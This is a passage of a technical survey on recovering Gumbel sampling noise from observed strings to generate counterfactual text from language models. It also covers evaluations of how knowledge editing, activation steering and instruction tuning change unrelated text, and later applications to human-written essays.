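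## Recovering the noise behind an observed string, 2024 to 2025

Chatzi and colleagues can replay a reply because their sampler recorded the noise, but most text from language models comes without such a record. Ravfogel and colleagues released a method for this case in November 2024, and it appeared at ICLR 2025. It needs only the tokens of the string, the original model and the changed model. At every position, the observed token must have had the largest sum of logit and noise, which excludes some noise values and makes others more likely. The method draws a noise table that meets this condition at every position, a step called hindsight Gumbel sampling, and then runs the changed model with that table.

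### A causal model with no longest string

A string has no maximum length, so Ravfogel and colleagues' SCM has infinitely many positions, each with a row of noise, a row of logits and a token. An SCM with 500 rows of noise would describe a different sampler that always stops at 500 tokens.

In a causal model with infinitely many variables, the functions and the noise may not determine the variables' values. Suppose $X_1$ copies $X_2$, $X_2$ copies $X_3$, and so on forever. All the functions hold if every variable is 0, and they also hold if every variable is 1. Ravfogel and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring an order in which tracing any variable's causes backwards reaches the beginning after finitely many steps. A language model satisfies this requirement because each token depends only on its own row of noise and the tokens before it. Given the noise table, we can therefore compute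 the tokens in order up to any position.

Interventions on the model act through the logits. Write $h$ for the part of the network that turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a representation, and $e_w$ for token $w$'s row in the matrix that turns this list into logits:

$$\ell(w;\, w_{<t}) = e_w \cdot h(w_{<t}).$$

Editing a fact into the model's weights or training the model further replaces $h$, the matrix or both. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations while it runs, doesn't change the weights but still gives a new $h$, because the same text now leads to a different representation. All of these interventions can change the logits at every position, since one network computes them all. Overwriting a token changes a single function in the SCM and affects only the text after it.

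### The largest sum does not depend on which token won

In the blog post *gumbel max*, Dinh (2016) asked whether the Gumbel-max trick could run backwards, so that we could learn about the noise from the outcome it produced. Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014) had already worked out the mathematics in *A\* Sampling* as a way to draw exact samples from continuous distributions.

Write $S_i = \ell_i + G_i$ for the sum of token $i$'s logit and noise. It is at most $s$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\ell_i - s})$, and the derivative of this function, its density, is $e^{\ell_i - s}\exp(-e^{\ell_i - s})$. For token $k$ to win with the sum $s$, its own sum must equal $s$ and every other sum must be smaller. The noise values are independent, so we multiply:

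$$e^{\ell_k - s}\exp(-e^{\ell_k - s}) \prod_{i \ne k} \exp(-e^{\ell_i - s}) \;=\; e^{\ell_k - s}\exp(-Z e^{-s}), \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{\ell_i}.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $Z$ splits the result into two factors:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{Z} \;\cdot\; Z e^{-s} \exp(-Z e^{-s}).$$

The left factor is the softmax probability of token $k$, so the factorization is another proof of the Gumbel-max trick. The right factor is the density of a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z$ and does not depend on $k$, so the largest sum has the same distribution whichever token is sampled. If the logits are log probabilities, $Z$ is 1 and the largest sum follows the standard Gumbel distribution.

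The poster session makes this less surprising. With eight students and two professors arriving per hour, the first visitor takes six minutes to arrive on average. Professors are rarely first, but hearing that the first visitor was a professor doesn't change this estimate.

The noise of the winning token depends on which token won, because it equals the largest sum of logit and noise minus that token's logit. For example, if the original model gives Paris a probability of 0.7 and London a probability of 0.1 after "The Louvre is in", the winning token's noise averages 0.93 when Paris wins and 2.88 when London wins. Before the winner is observed, the noise for each token averages 0.58.

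We know only that the other tokens' sums are smaller than the winner's. Given the winner's sum $s$, these sums are still independent, and each follows its usual Gumbel distribution truncated at $s$. Maddison lists this as one of four basic properties of Gumbel noise in *Gumbel Machinery*, a blog post that answers Dinh's question.

### Drawing a number below a limit

A program now needs random numbers from a Gumbel distribution that stops at $s$. Vieira, in *Generating truncated random variates*, describes the general method, which works for any distribution whose cumulative function we can invert. Ravfogel and colleagues cite it for this step. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and find the value $x$ below which the cut-off distribution has the probability $u$. For token $i$ this means

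$$\frac{\exp(-e^{\ell_i - x})}{\exp(-e^{\ell_i - s})} = u .$$

Taking logarithms gives $e^{\ell_i - x} = e^{\ell_i - s} - \log u$. Since the noise is $G_i = x - \ell_i$,

$$G_i = -\log\!\big(e^{\ell_i - s} - \log u\big).$$

Without the term $e^{\ell_i - s}$, this would be the usual formula for Gumbel noise, $-\log(-\log u)$. The term lowers the result so that the token's sum stays below $s$.

Maddison gives a few lines of code that do the same thing with waiting times. For each losing token, the code draws an ordinary Gumbel sum, converts it to a waiting time, adds the winner's waiting time, and converts the total back. This works because exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the first token has arrived, the remaining wait for each of the others has the same distribution as it had at the start. The code returns sums of logit and noise, so a program must subtract the original model's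 logits before replaying the noise.

Drawing rows of noise until one produces the observed token is much slower than the direct method, which always needs just one row. A token with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is 1.4 for Paris, 10 for London and 10,000 for a token with a probability of 0.0001. Each attempt needs one number for every token in the vocabulary.

Drawing the winner first and everything else below it is a special case of what Maddison and colleagues call the top-down construction. The construction draws the largest sum and its outcome, divides the remaining outcomes into two groups, draws the largest sum in each group subject to the limit already set, and continues until no outcomes are left. Maddison and colleagues prove that how the outcomes are divided does not affect the distribution of the sums. Huijben and colleagues restate the construction for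 a finite list of outcomes. In hindsight Gumbel sampling, the winner is the token in the observed text, and every other token forms its own group.

If we recover noise in this way for many strings sampled from the original model and replay it through the changed model, the resulting strings have the same distribution as ordinary samples from the changed model. The same held for noise recovered from the recorded episodes of Buesing and colleagues.

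### Why each position can be treated separately

The noise at one position can affect the logits at all later ones, because it helps to choose the tokens that the model reads next. It might therefore seem that we have to infer the whole table at once. For a fully observed string this isn't necessary. The probability of a table $U$ given the string $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(U_t)\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big(\ell(w;\, w_{<t}) + U_t(w)\big)\right],$$

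where the bracket equals 1 if row $t$ selects the observed token and 0 if it doesn't. The observed tokens fix the text before each position, so the logits in the bracket are known numbers, and each factor contains only one row. The rows were independent before we saw the string and they remain independent afterwards.

This would fail if one word of the string were missing. The logits after the gap would depend on the missing word, and therefore on the noise that selected it. The later words would then also carry information about that row of noise.

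The product ends at $T$, the position of the end token. The string gives no information about later rows, so they keep their original distribution.

To recover the noise, we need the logits that the sampler used, after any division by a temperature or removal of unlikely tokens. In the Louvre example, the Paris string keeps Paris with probability 43% at temperature 1, but 22% if both models sample at temperature 0.5. We also need the exact tokens, because a model can often write the same word as one token or as several, and each version corresponds to different rows of noise.

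### The procedure, line by line

The procedure takes an observed string of $T$ tokens, including the end token, and produces one counterfactual string. Lines 1 to 4 recover the noise, and lines 5 to 8 regenerate the text.

1. Run the original model over the prompt and the observed string, and record the logits $\ell_t$ at every position.
2. For each position $t$, draw the largest sum $M_t$ from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z_t$.
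3. Set the noise of the observed token to $U_t(w_t) = M_t - \ell_t(w_t)$.
4. For every other token $v$, draw a uniform number $u$ and set $U_t(v) = -\log\big(e^{\ell_t(v) - M_t} - \log u\big)$.
5. Start again from the prompt alone, at position 1.
6. Run the changed model on the prompt and the counterfactual tokens so far, and record its logits.
7. Add row $t$ of the recovered noise if $t \le T$. If the new text is already longer than the observed string, draw a fresh row of standard Gumbel noise and add that.
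8. Take the token with the largest sum. Stop if it is the end token, and otherwise return to line 6 for the next position.

Only line 1 uses the original model. In line 6, the changed model reads its own earlier tokens instead of the observed ones, so a change at one position carries over to the next. Suppose the observed string is "The Louvre is in Paris, France", and the replay turns Paris into Rome. The changed model gives France a probability of 0.95 after Paris but 0.01 after Rome, where it gives Italy 0.95. The noise that selected France is still in the table, but it is large enough to select France again in only about 1% of the noise tables consistent with the original string. The counterfactual will therefore almost always place Rome in Italy.

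If line 6 used the original model instead of the changed one, the procedure would return the observed string whatever noise it drew. This is an easy way to test an implementation.

If the program draws each row of noise only when it needs it, the number of noise values is the vocabulary size times the length of the counterfactual. GPT2-XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a counterfactual of 50 tokens takes about 2.5 million random numbers. A Llama 3 model, with a vocabulary of about 128,000, needs 6.4 million. Drawing these numbers takes little compute compared with running the network. The original model can process the observed string in a single pass because all the text is already there, while the changed model has to generate its string one token at a time. One counterfactual therefore takes about as much compute as generating a string of that length normally, plus the single pass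 through the original model. Further counterfactuals of the same string can reuse the logits from line 1.

A program could also avoid drawing most of the random numbers. A* Sampling is named after A* search, which explores the most promising options first and stops when no remaining option can be better. Maddison and colleagues note that adding the difference between two sets of logits to the sums for one distribution gives valid sums for the other, which is the same calculation as replaying noise through a changed model. The program could draw the tokens' original sums in descending order, add each token's change in logit, and stop when adding the largest change to the next original sum couldn't beat the best new sum so far. It is unclear whether this saves time in practice, since graphics processors draw a full row of random numbers very quickly.

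### One draw for the Louvre string

In the invented Louvre example, the original model gives Paris 0.7, Rome 0.2 and London 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The observed continuation is Paris. We use log probabilities as logits, so line 2 draws the largest sum from the standard Gumbel distribution. Suppose it comes out as 0.5. The noise for Paris is then $0.5 - \log 0.7$, or 0.857. Suppose the uniform numbers in line 4 are 0.6 for Rome and 0.3 for London. For Rome,

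$$U = -\log\big(0.2\, e^{-0.5} - \log 0.6\big) = -\log(0.121 + 0.511) = 0.459,$$

and the same formula gives −0.235 for London. The table shows this noise with both models.

| Token | Noise | Original logit | Original sum | Changed logit | Changed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.857 | −0.357 | **0.500** | −1.204 | −0.347 |
| Rome | 0.459 | −1.609 | −1.151 | −0.511 | **−0.052** |
| London | −0.235 | −2.303 | −2.537 | −2.303 | −2.537 |

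With this noise, the string would have contained Rome. But this result depends on numbers that nobody observed. If the largest sum had been 1.5 and the uniform numbers the same, the edited model's sums would have been 0.653 for Paris and 0.077 for Rome, and the string would still have contained Paris.

We can calculate how often each happens. The edit lowers the logit of Paris by 0.85 and raises that of Rome by 1.10, so Rome overtakes Paris if its original sum was less than 1.95 behind. London's logit doesn't change, so London can overtake Paris only if it was less than 0.85 behind. For a given largest sum $M$, the probability that neither of them overtakes Paris is

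$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{4}{3}\, e^{-M}\right).$$

This is 11% if $M$ is −0.5, 45% if it is 0.5, 74% if it is 1.5 and 90% if it is 2.5. A large $M$ means Paris had high noise and probably a comfortable lead. Averaging over all values of $M$ gives 3/7, or 43%, the same as the agreement formula gave for Gumbel noise.

An observed string therefore has a distribution of counterfactuals, here 43% Paris, 53% Rome and 4% London, and each run of the procedure draws one of them. Chatzi and colleagues get a single counterfactual because they know the noise. The noise behind the Paris string was also one particular row, but we can't tell which from the text.

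The number of draws needed depends on the question. One counterfactual per string is enough to estimate an edit's average effect on a thousand strings, because the randomness in individual draws mostly averages out. Determining what one particular sentence would have been requires many draws for that sentence, and these may be divided almost evenly among different results.

An error in the noise formula is easy to miss because the observed token still wins under the original model. The version in a footnote of A* Sampling contains Euler's constant, 0.577, which suits a Gumbel distribution shifted so that its mean equals the logit. The paper's main text defines the distribution without this shift. Combining the footnote's formula with the main text's definition would make the losing tokens' sampled sums too low, and the Paris string would appear to keep Paris 57% of the time instead of 43%.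 Checking with an unchanged model would not catch this error, but comparing many replayed strings with ordinary samples from the changed model would.

### How minimal the pair is

Ravfogel and colleagues claim that a string and its counterfactual form a minimal pair. In one sense, this holds even when the noise is only a plausible reconstruction, because both strings use the same noise and any difference between them must come from the intervention. This assumes that the sampler used Gumbel-max, or that we accept the argument from choice theory for treating it as if it did.

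The word "minimal" also suggests that the two texts differ as little as possible, and shared noise doesn't guarantee that. Even for a single token, Gumbel noise changes slightly more strings than the two models' probabilities require. In longer strings, even small changes in probability are likely to change at least one token. If every token in a 50-token string had a probability of 0.90, and an intervention lowered each of these to 0.88 and raised the alternatives in proportion, then by the agreement formula each token would stay the same with probability 0.88/0.90, or 97.8%. The rows of noise are independent, and both models read the same text until the first change, so the whole string would stay the same with probability $(0.88/0.90)^{50}$, about 32%.

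A change in a pair also doesn't have to reflect a tendency of the changed model. Suppose a model gives "Monday" and "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5 each, and an edit about museums shifts these to 0.495 and 0.505. One Monday string in a hundred then becomes a Tuesday string. The edit caused the change in each of those strings, since the original model wrote "Monday" with the same noise. But the two words had almost equal sums, so a slight shift reversed their order. Someone who reads only such a pair might conclude that the edit affects what the model writes about days of the week, when the actual shift is half a percentage point. Comparing how often each model writes "Tuesday", which is the interventional question, would show how small the effect is.

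Recovered noise is also less informative for tokens that the original model was unlikely to choose. When Paris wins with a sum of 0.5, the fact that London lost rules out only the highest 6% of London's possible noise values. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, losing rules out only the highest 0.006%, so the token's noise is almost a fresh draw. This matters when an intervention moves most of the probability to such tokens, as when a steering vector makes a model switch from English to French. The observed English words then provide almost no information about which French words would have won, so the counterfactual is close to an ordinary sample from the steered model. The two strings are hardly more alike than independent samples would be, even though the procedure used the same noise for both.

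The same can happen late in a long string, once the texts have diverged or the rows of noise have shifted. Line 7 always uses fresh noise past the end of the observed string. If the original has 20 tokens and the counterfactual has 60, the noise for the last 40 is unrelated to the original string, so two replays that agree on the first 20 tokens can still end differently.

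## What steering and editing did to unrelated text, 2024 to 2026

Ravfogel and colleagues used the recovered noise to measure how much common interventions change unrelated text. They tested five changed models. Two were copies of GPT2-XL with one altered fact each, and a third was GPT2-XL steered towards writing about women. The other two were versions of Llama 3 8B, one steered towards truthful answers and one trained to follow instructions. They conclude in their abstract that such techniques have "considerable undesired side effects". For some of these interventions, the changes to unrelated text are predictable from how the intervention works.

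### Rewriting a fact in the weights

The first two changed models were made with MEMIT, a method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023) that inserts facts into a language model by calculating new values for some of its weights. It can insert thousands of facts at once, and the paper tests it on GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Ravfogel and colleagues used it for only two edits. One changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and the other changed the natural habitat of koalas from Australia to New Zealand.

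MEMIT changes weights in several layers of the network. In each of these layers, a matrix $W$ multiplies a list of numbers $k$, called a key, that the network has computed from the text so far. The product feeds into the rest of the network. Let $k$ be the key when the network reads "Louvre", and let $r$ be the difference between the output that would lead to "Rome" and the output that the matrix gives now. The edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $\Delta k$ comes close to $r$, while the outputs for ordinary text change as little as possible on average. If $C$ is the sum of $k_i k_i^\top$ over keys from a large sample of ordinary text, the solution for a single fact is

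$$\Delta = r\, k^\top (C + k k^\top)^{-1}.$$

For any other text, with key $k'$, the output of the layer then changes by

$$\Delta k' = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{1 + k^\top C^{-1} k}\; r .$$

The fraction is a single number, so the edit pushes the layer's output in the same direction $r$ for every text, and only the size and sign of the push vary. If $k^\top C^{-1} k$ is 49, the Louvre text receives 98% of the intended push, and a text about something else, for which $k^\top C^{-1} k'$ is 0.5, receives 1%. The push is zero only if $k^\top C^{-1} k' = 0$, which would be a coincidence. The method therefore has some effect on unrelated text, and the open question is how large it is.

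### Steering towards truth and towards women

Steering changes the network's activations instead of its weights. The truthfulness method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). A language model's layers contain components called attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. According to the paper's forum summary, some heads have clearly different activations for true and false statements. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people to false answers, a simple classifier that read these activations was right up to 83% of the time, while the model's own answers scored only 30%. This suggests that the network had information it didn't use in its answers.

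The method first picks the heads where the difference is clearest. For each one, it finds the direction $\theta$ from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, and measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along that direction. Whenever the model generates a token, each chosen head's activation $x$ becomes

$$x + \alpha\, \sigma\, \theta,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This shift is the same for every text, so someone can store it permanently as a constant term in the model. The Hugging Face user jujipotle did this for several models, and the model card for jujipotle's *honest llama 7B* gives the settings as $\alpha = 15$ and 48 heads. That model has 1,024 heads, so the shift affects fewer than one in twenty, but it moves each of those by 15 standard deviations. It does so for a question about medieval astronomy and for a sentence about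 a football club alike.

The gender intervention, MiMiC, takes its name from "minimally modified counterfactuals". It starts from two collections of representations, one from texts about men and one from texts about women. It then finds the smallest shift, on average, that gives the first collection the same mean and the same spread in every direction as the second. With means $\mu_m$ and $\mu_w$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_m$ and $\Sigma_w$, each representation $h$ becomes

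$$h' = \mu_w + A\,(h - \mu_m), \qquad A = \Sigma_m^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_m^{1/2}\,\Sigma_w\,\Sigma_m^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_m^{-1/2}.$$

In one dimension, this moves $h$ so that it lies as many standard deviations from the women's mean as it did from the men's, in the same direction. If the men's values have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the women's have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a value of −0.5 moves to 2.

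The shift is minimal in the space of representations, but not necessarily in the text. It also carries over every average difference between the two collections, including those unrelated to gender. If the biographies of women mention hospitals and schools more often, the steered model will tend to mention them more often too.

Instruction tuning is a much broader intervention. Developers take a model that has only learned to continue text and train it further on examples of requests and good replies, which changes all the weights. Ravfogel and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with its Instruct version. Side effects are harder to define here because developers want the training to change how the model writes in general. Still, a reader might not expect it to change how the model continues an encyclopedia sentence.

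### Five hundred Wikipedia openings

In the first experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens. They did not choose these openings to involve the Louvre, koalas, truthfulness or gender. They then recovered noise for each continuation, replayed it through the changed model, and measured the normalized edit distance between the two strings.

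With MEMIT, the distance was about 10 to 15%, and it was larger for steering and instruction tuning. Editing one fact about a museum thus changed, on average, roughly one token in eight of text about other subjects. If the software sampled with Gumbel noise, or if we accept Gumbel-max as the mechanism, the intervention caused these differences.

That establishes the cause of the differences but doesn't mean they are large in any useful sense. A string's tokens are drawn one after another, and the effect of a small shift in probability grows along the string. Suppose the changed model has a fixed chance of picking a different token at each position until the two texts diverge. The table shows the result for a string of 25 tokens.

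| Chance of a different token at each position | Strings that stay identical | Tokens at or after the first change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 12% |
| 2% | 60% | 22% |
| 5% | 28% | 45% |
| 10% | 7% | 67% |

The middle column is the chance of no change raised to the power of 25. At 2%, this is $0.98^{25} = 0.60$. If the two strings have the same length, the last column is an upper limit on the average share of tokens that differ, because the texts agree up to the first change. After that, the changed model is conditioned on a different text from the original model, so its later tokens can differ for reasons that have little to do with the edit. If the first change also makes a phrase longer or shorter, the rows of noise no longer line up and much of the remaining text is sampled afresh.

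A 1% chance of changing each token would therefore be enough to produce a distance of 12%, within the range for MEMIT, if everything after the first change were different. If half of the later tokens stayed the same, the chance would have to be about 2%. These figures are rough because the real chance varies a great deal between positions. Hardly any edit could change the word after "United States of", but even a slight one might change the next name in a list of footballers.

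By the agreement bounds for Gumbel noise, if shared noise gives a different token 1% of the time, the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions is between 0.5% and 1%. An edit that changed an eighth of all unrelated text may have moved less than one percentage point of probability at a typical position, so that figure alone does not show that the model is badly damaged.

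The side effects are still real, because users see strings, not probabilities. But when a user sees answers from the unedited and edited models on different days, the answers also come from different random draws, which would usually change the text far more than the edit does.

### The Louvre in Rome, some of the time

The second experiment used text that the interventions were meant to change. Ravfogel and colleagues generated counterfactuals of 75 sentences about the Louvre under the edited GPT2-XL. The museum was in Rome in 41 of them (54.6%) and still in Paris in the other 34. With so few sentences, the true share for Rome could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 66%.

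The 45.4% is the share of sentences originally placing the Louvre in Paris that still do so after the edit. It can differ from the interventional rate, which is how often the edited model writes Paris when it samples afresh, because the noise recovered from sentences that said Paris favors Paris. In the invented example from earlier sections, the edited model writes Paris in 30% of fresh samples, while 43% of the strings that originally said Paris keep it. The gap is small if the original model was nearly certain of Paris. For instance, if it wrote Paris with probability 0.9 and Rome otherwise, a share of 45.4% would correspond to a fresh rate of 41%. So the edit probably did fail in a large minority of cases, but finding the exact failure rate requires fresh samples from the edited model.

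The edit also changed other content in these sentences. Some changes were necessary, since a sentence that places the museum in Rome can't sensibly go on to mention the Seine, but others were not. A count of edited tokens includes both kinds, and only someone reading the pairs can tell them apart.

In some of the gender-steering pairs that Ravfogel and colleagues print, the person's workplace changes but the pronoun remains "he". Taken at face value, the steering failed to change gender and changed something else instead.

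A small calculation suggests how this can happen without any special link between gender and workplaces. Suppose that where the pronoun appears, the original model gives "he" a probability of 0.98 and "she" 0.02, which is plausible if the text already contains a man's name. Suppose steering is fairly strong here and raises the logit of "she" relative to "he" by 1.6, which multiplies its odds by 5. The probability of "he" drops to 0.91, and 93% of the strings with "he" keep it. Now suppose the text next names an employer, with twenty equally likely candidates. Steering has little effect on these, raising the logits of ten by 0.3 and lowering the other ten by 0.3. By the agreement formula, the employer changes in 15% of strings.

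The shift at the employer is much smaller than the one at the pronoun, yet it changes the text twice as often. Shared noise preserves a token when the original model was sure of it, and models are least sure of the names of employers, towns and universities. We should therefore expect almost any intervention to change such details, even one that has nothing to do with work. The steering vector may also have picked up real differences between men's and women's jobs. Checking this requires counting, over many fresh samples, whether the steered model writes about particular kinds of workplace more often than the original does.

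### What an edit distance counts

Normalized edit distance gives every token the same weight. In the invented sentence "The clinic treated 40 patients and reported no deaths", changing "no" to "nine" replaces one word out of nine, a distance of 11%. Rewriting the sentence as "The clinic treated 40 people, none of whom died" replaces five out of nine, or 56%, but hardly changes the meaning. An average distance over 500 strings therefore doesn't show whether an edit mostly changed the meaning or only the wording.

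This matters most when comparing interventions. Instruction tuning may well change many words but leave most facts intact, in which case it would look worse than MEMIT on this measure while being less harmful. Ravfogel and colleagues print examples, which help, but a reader can't infer from a few pairs how common each kind of change is. People or another language model could sort the pairs into rewordings, changed facts and nonsense. One could also check whether an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome moves other Paris landmarks there too.

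The distances also lack a baseline, because the reported experiments do not have the changed model continue the same openings with fresh noise. Chatzi and colleagues ran that comparison when they changed a word in a reply. Two independent samples from the same model, with the same five-word opening, would show how large a distance to expect without shared noise. If they typically differ in, say, 85% of their tokens, then 12% is small and most of the original string has survived. For a strong intervention such as instruction tuning, the fresh-noise comparison would show whether replaying the noise preserved any more of the original string than reusing the opening alone would have.

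A second comparison would deal with the compounding by adding a random change to GPT2-XL's weights, of the same size and in the same layers as the MEMIT edit, and running the 500 openings again. If the random change also gives a distance of 12%, the finding would mostly be about how sensitive sampled text is to any disturbance, and we would learn little from it about knowledge editing. If the random change gives 3%, the edit is doing something more specific to unrelated text.

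Running both models on the original string avoids compounding, because both receive the same text at every position. Dividing the result of the agreement formula by the original model's probability for the observed token then gives the probability that this token stays the same under shared noise. The calculation needs one pass through each model and no random numbers, and multiplying the results for all positions gives the exact probability that the whole string stays the same. The individual probabilities also show which tokens are most likely to change. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 1.00, 0.70 and 0.99 of staying the same, the whole string stays the same 67% of the time, and nearly all the risk comes from the fourth token. Averaging these probabilities over the Wikipedia continuations would measure how much an edit disturbs text at a single step, whereas the edit distance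 between finished strings also includes the effects of everything that happens afterwards.

### Which Llama was the original?

The truthfulness result has its own problem, because the steering can't be switched off to get back to the original model. Ravfogel and colleagues point to jujipotle's *honest_llama3_8B_instruct* as the changed model, and its files are a complete model rather than a separate addition. The four weight files total about 16 gigabytes, which is what 8 billion parameters take at two bytes each. Anyone making a comparison therefore has to pick a second complete model to serve as the original. The changed model's name suggests that jujipotle added the steering to the Instruct version of Llama 3.

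If the second model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two models differ only in the steering, and the distance measures its effect. If it was the base Llama 3 8B, the distance also includes the effect of instruction tuning, which changed the continuations considerably by itself. Ravfogel and colleagues call the original model LLaMA3-8b, which reads like the base version but could mean either. The checkpoint's files don't record which model it was compared with. Until the comparison code shows which model was used, the truthfulness figure is best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of steering.

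To measure the effect of steering directly, one could replay the noise behind each base-model string through both the Instruct model and the steered one, then compare all three texts. The distance between the Instruct text and the steered text would give the effect of steering in the setting where it was applied. The test would still not be very natural, because an Instruct model normally receives a conversation with speaker markers, and here it receives the first five words of an encyclopedia sentence.

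### Other evidence on side effects

Li and colleagues, who introduced truthfulness steering, tested it on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Steering raised the share of truthful answers to TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also report a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which they manage by adjusting the strength of the steering. The benchmark's reference answers include "I have no comment", which is true but unhelpful, so a model can become more truthful either by giving more accurate information or by making fewer claims.

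This is consistent with the noise-matched result in that the steering changed more than its target, but the two tests measure different things. Li and colleagues scored answers to questions that the steering was designed for, so their trade-off describes the model's general tendency on such questions. The Wikipedia experiment followed individual strings on unrelated subjects. A loss of helpfulness on TruthfulQA doesn't predict how much a sentence about a railway station will change, and the changed sentence may be just as good as the original.

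Researchers usually test a knowledge edit with short prompts. They check whether the model gives the new fact, whether it still does so when the question is rephrased, and whether it gives the old answers about similar subjects. These tests look at the first few tokens after a prompt, so an edited model can pass all of them and still write different text at length. The noise-matched experiment covers free text on arbitrary subjects, so it could detect changes that the short prompts miss. It can't show whether those changes are errors, which the short prompts are good at testing.

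Pona and colleagues came closest to repeating Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, using biographies from GPT2-XL steered towards women. They compared replay with fresh sampling, which supplies part of the missing baseline. Replay made the person's original profession more likely than fresh sampling did in only 59% of cases, so the replayed biographies preserved little more about a person's work than new ones would have. The changed workplaces in Ravfogel and colleagues' examples fit this pattern, which weakens the case for treating each change as a specific effect of the steering. Pona and colleagues also tested a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, but there they changed the prompt and not the model.

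The later studies that share noise, on ranking models and on a mobile network agent, addressed different questions. Beckers (2026) notes that Ravfogel and colleagues' approach allows counterfactual questions about a language model's own parameters, but leaves these for future work. Apparently no one has published a repeat of the Wikipedia test on a newer model, with or without the comparisons needed to interpret a distance of 10 or 15%, so the evidence still comes from GPT2-XL (2019) and Llama 3 8B (2024). Larger models often give their top choice for the next token a higher probability, so small shifts would change less of their text. This prediction would be easy to test.

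## Recovering noise from text that people wrote, 2025 to 2026

Recovering noise requires only a string's tokens and a model's logits at each position, so a program can do it for any text, including a student's essay. But the derivation assumes that the model sampled the string, which is not true of the essay. Ravfogel and colleagues state this assumption in their proposition, and in their experiments they recovered noise only from strings that the original model generated. In 2026, several groups applied the same formulas to text that people wrote.

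### What the noise behind an essay means

For an essay written by a student, the procedure gives the Gumbel noise that would have made a particular model write the same essay. The student drew no such noise, so the procedure does not literally recover anything. A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, gives different noise for the same words.

If a model did sample a large set of strings, the noise recovered from all of them together follows the Gumbel distribution. For text by people this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose people choose token $i$ at some position with probability $q_i$, and the model gives it $p_i$. Learning that $i$ won divides the density of every row of noise that selects $i$ by $p_i$, and rules out all other rows. Averaging over people's choices then multiplies the ordinary density of a row $u$ by

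$$\frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad i = \arg\max_w\,[\ell(w) + u(w)].$$

If one student in a hundred makes a spelling mistake that the model gives a probability of 0.0001, rows that select this mistake are 100 times as common in the recovered noise as in real Gumbel noise. Replaying the recovered noise through a changed model therefore doesn't give ordinary samples from that model.

A model's own text can have the same problem. Ravfogel and colleagues generated their 75 Louvre sentences with nucleus sampling. If they then recovered the noise using the model's full probability distribution, these sentences also came from a different distribution than the formula assumes.

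The noise of the observed token averages 0.58 minus the natural logarithm of its probability. For the spelling mistake, which had a probability of 0.0001, this is 9.8, and a fresh Gumbel number exceeds that about once in 18,000 draws. The number stays in the table and makes the same mistake more likely in the replay. If a new prompt leaves the mistake's probability unchanged and shifts 20% of the probability among the other words, the agreement formula for shared Gumbel noise implies that the mistake returns in 83% of replays, compared with 0.01% of fresh samples. Even if the new prompt makes the mistake ten times less likely, it returns in about one replay in ten.

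Extreme noise can also put words where they don't belong. If the new text is a few words longer than the essay, the row with the 9.8 applies at a different place in the sentence. Even if the model gives the old word a probability of only 0.001 there, the replay chooses it about 91% of the time.

The mismatch matters more for some uses of the noise than for others. In *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used recovered noise to train models that generate many tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time but usually gives worse text. The fast model receives the noise as an extra input and learns which text corresponds to it. To avoid generating training text with the slower teacher model, GPT-2 Large, they recovered noise from an existing collection of text, "assuming its data was drawn from the teacher's distribution".

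The assumption is false, but the fast model did better when trained on the existing collection of text by people than on text that GPT-2 Large had generated. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely its output is under another language model, was 67.6 with the collection and 86.4 with the generated text (lower is better). Training without any noise gave 78.7. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fast model picked up GPT-2 Large's flaws from the generated text. The better result with text by people doesn't show that its noise was closer to real Gumbel noise.

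Kim, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Straight Flow*, tested the mismatch more directly. They also trained a fast model on noise recovered from existing text, a large collection of web pages, and then compared its output from fresh Gumbel noise with its output from recovered noise. When the model generated text in one step, the perplexity was 114.9 with fresh noise and 114.3 with recovered noise, and two other measures were the same. The mismatch was evidently too small to affect average quality. But a few words with extreme noise can have little effect on the average over a whole collection and still matter when someone replays a single essay. Web pages are also closer than children's essays to the text that language models learn from.

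### Rewriting an essay for a different score

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, replayed noise from student writing. Teachers often show students an example of excellent work, but the example may be so unlike a student's own text that the student can't see what to change. McNichols and colleagues wanted to show students a better version of their own text instead. The method has two stages:

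1. Recover noise from the student's text. The model reads a prompt with the scoring rubric, the assignment and the student's text itself, and the program computes noise that would have made the model write that text in reply.
2. Replay the noise after changing the score that the prompt asks for. At each position, the program chooses the token with the largest value of $\ell(w) + \beta\, g(w)$, where $g$ is the recovered noise and $\beta$ is a number that sets its strength.

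A larger $\beta$ keeps the new text closer to the old one but gives the model less freedom to follow the requested score. McNichols and colleagues chose 0.1 for one data set and 0.05 for the other.

McNichols and colleagues also trained the model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in two rounds, with a separate add-on to the model for each criterion in the rubric. In the first round, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write like the students by predicting a student's text from a prompt that names its score. In the second, direct preference optimization, it learned from pairs of texts on the same assignment, one with the score named in the prompt and one with a different score. This training raised the probability of the text with the matching score relative to the other.

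### How the method departs from the exact theory
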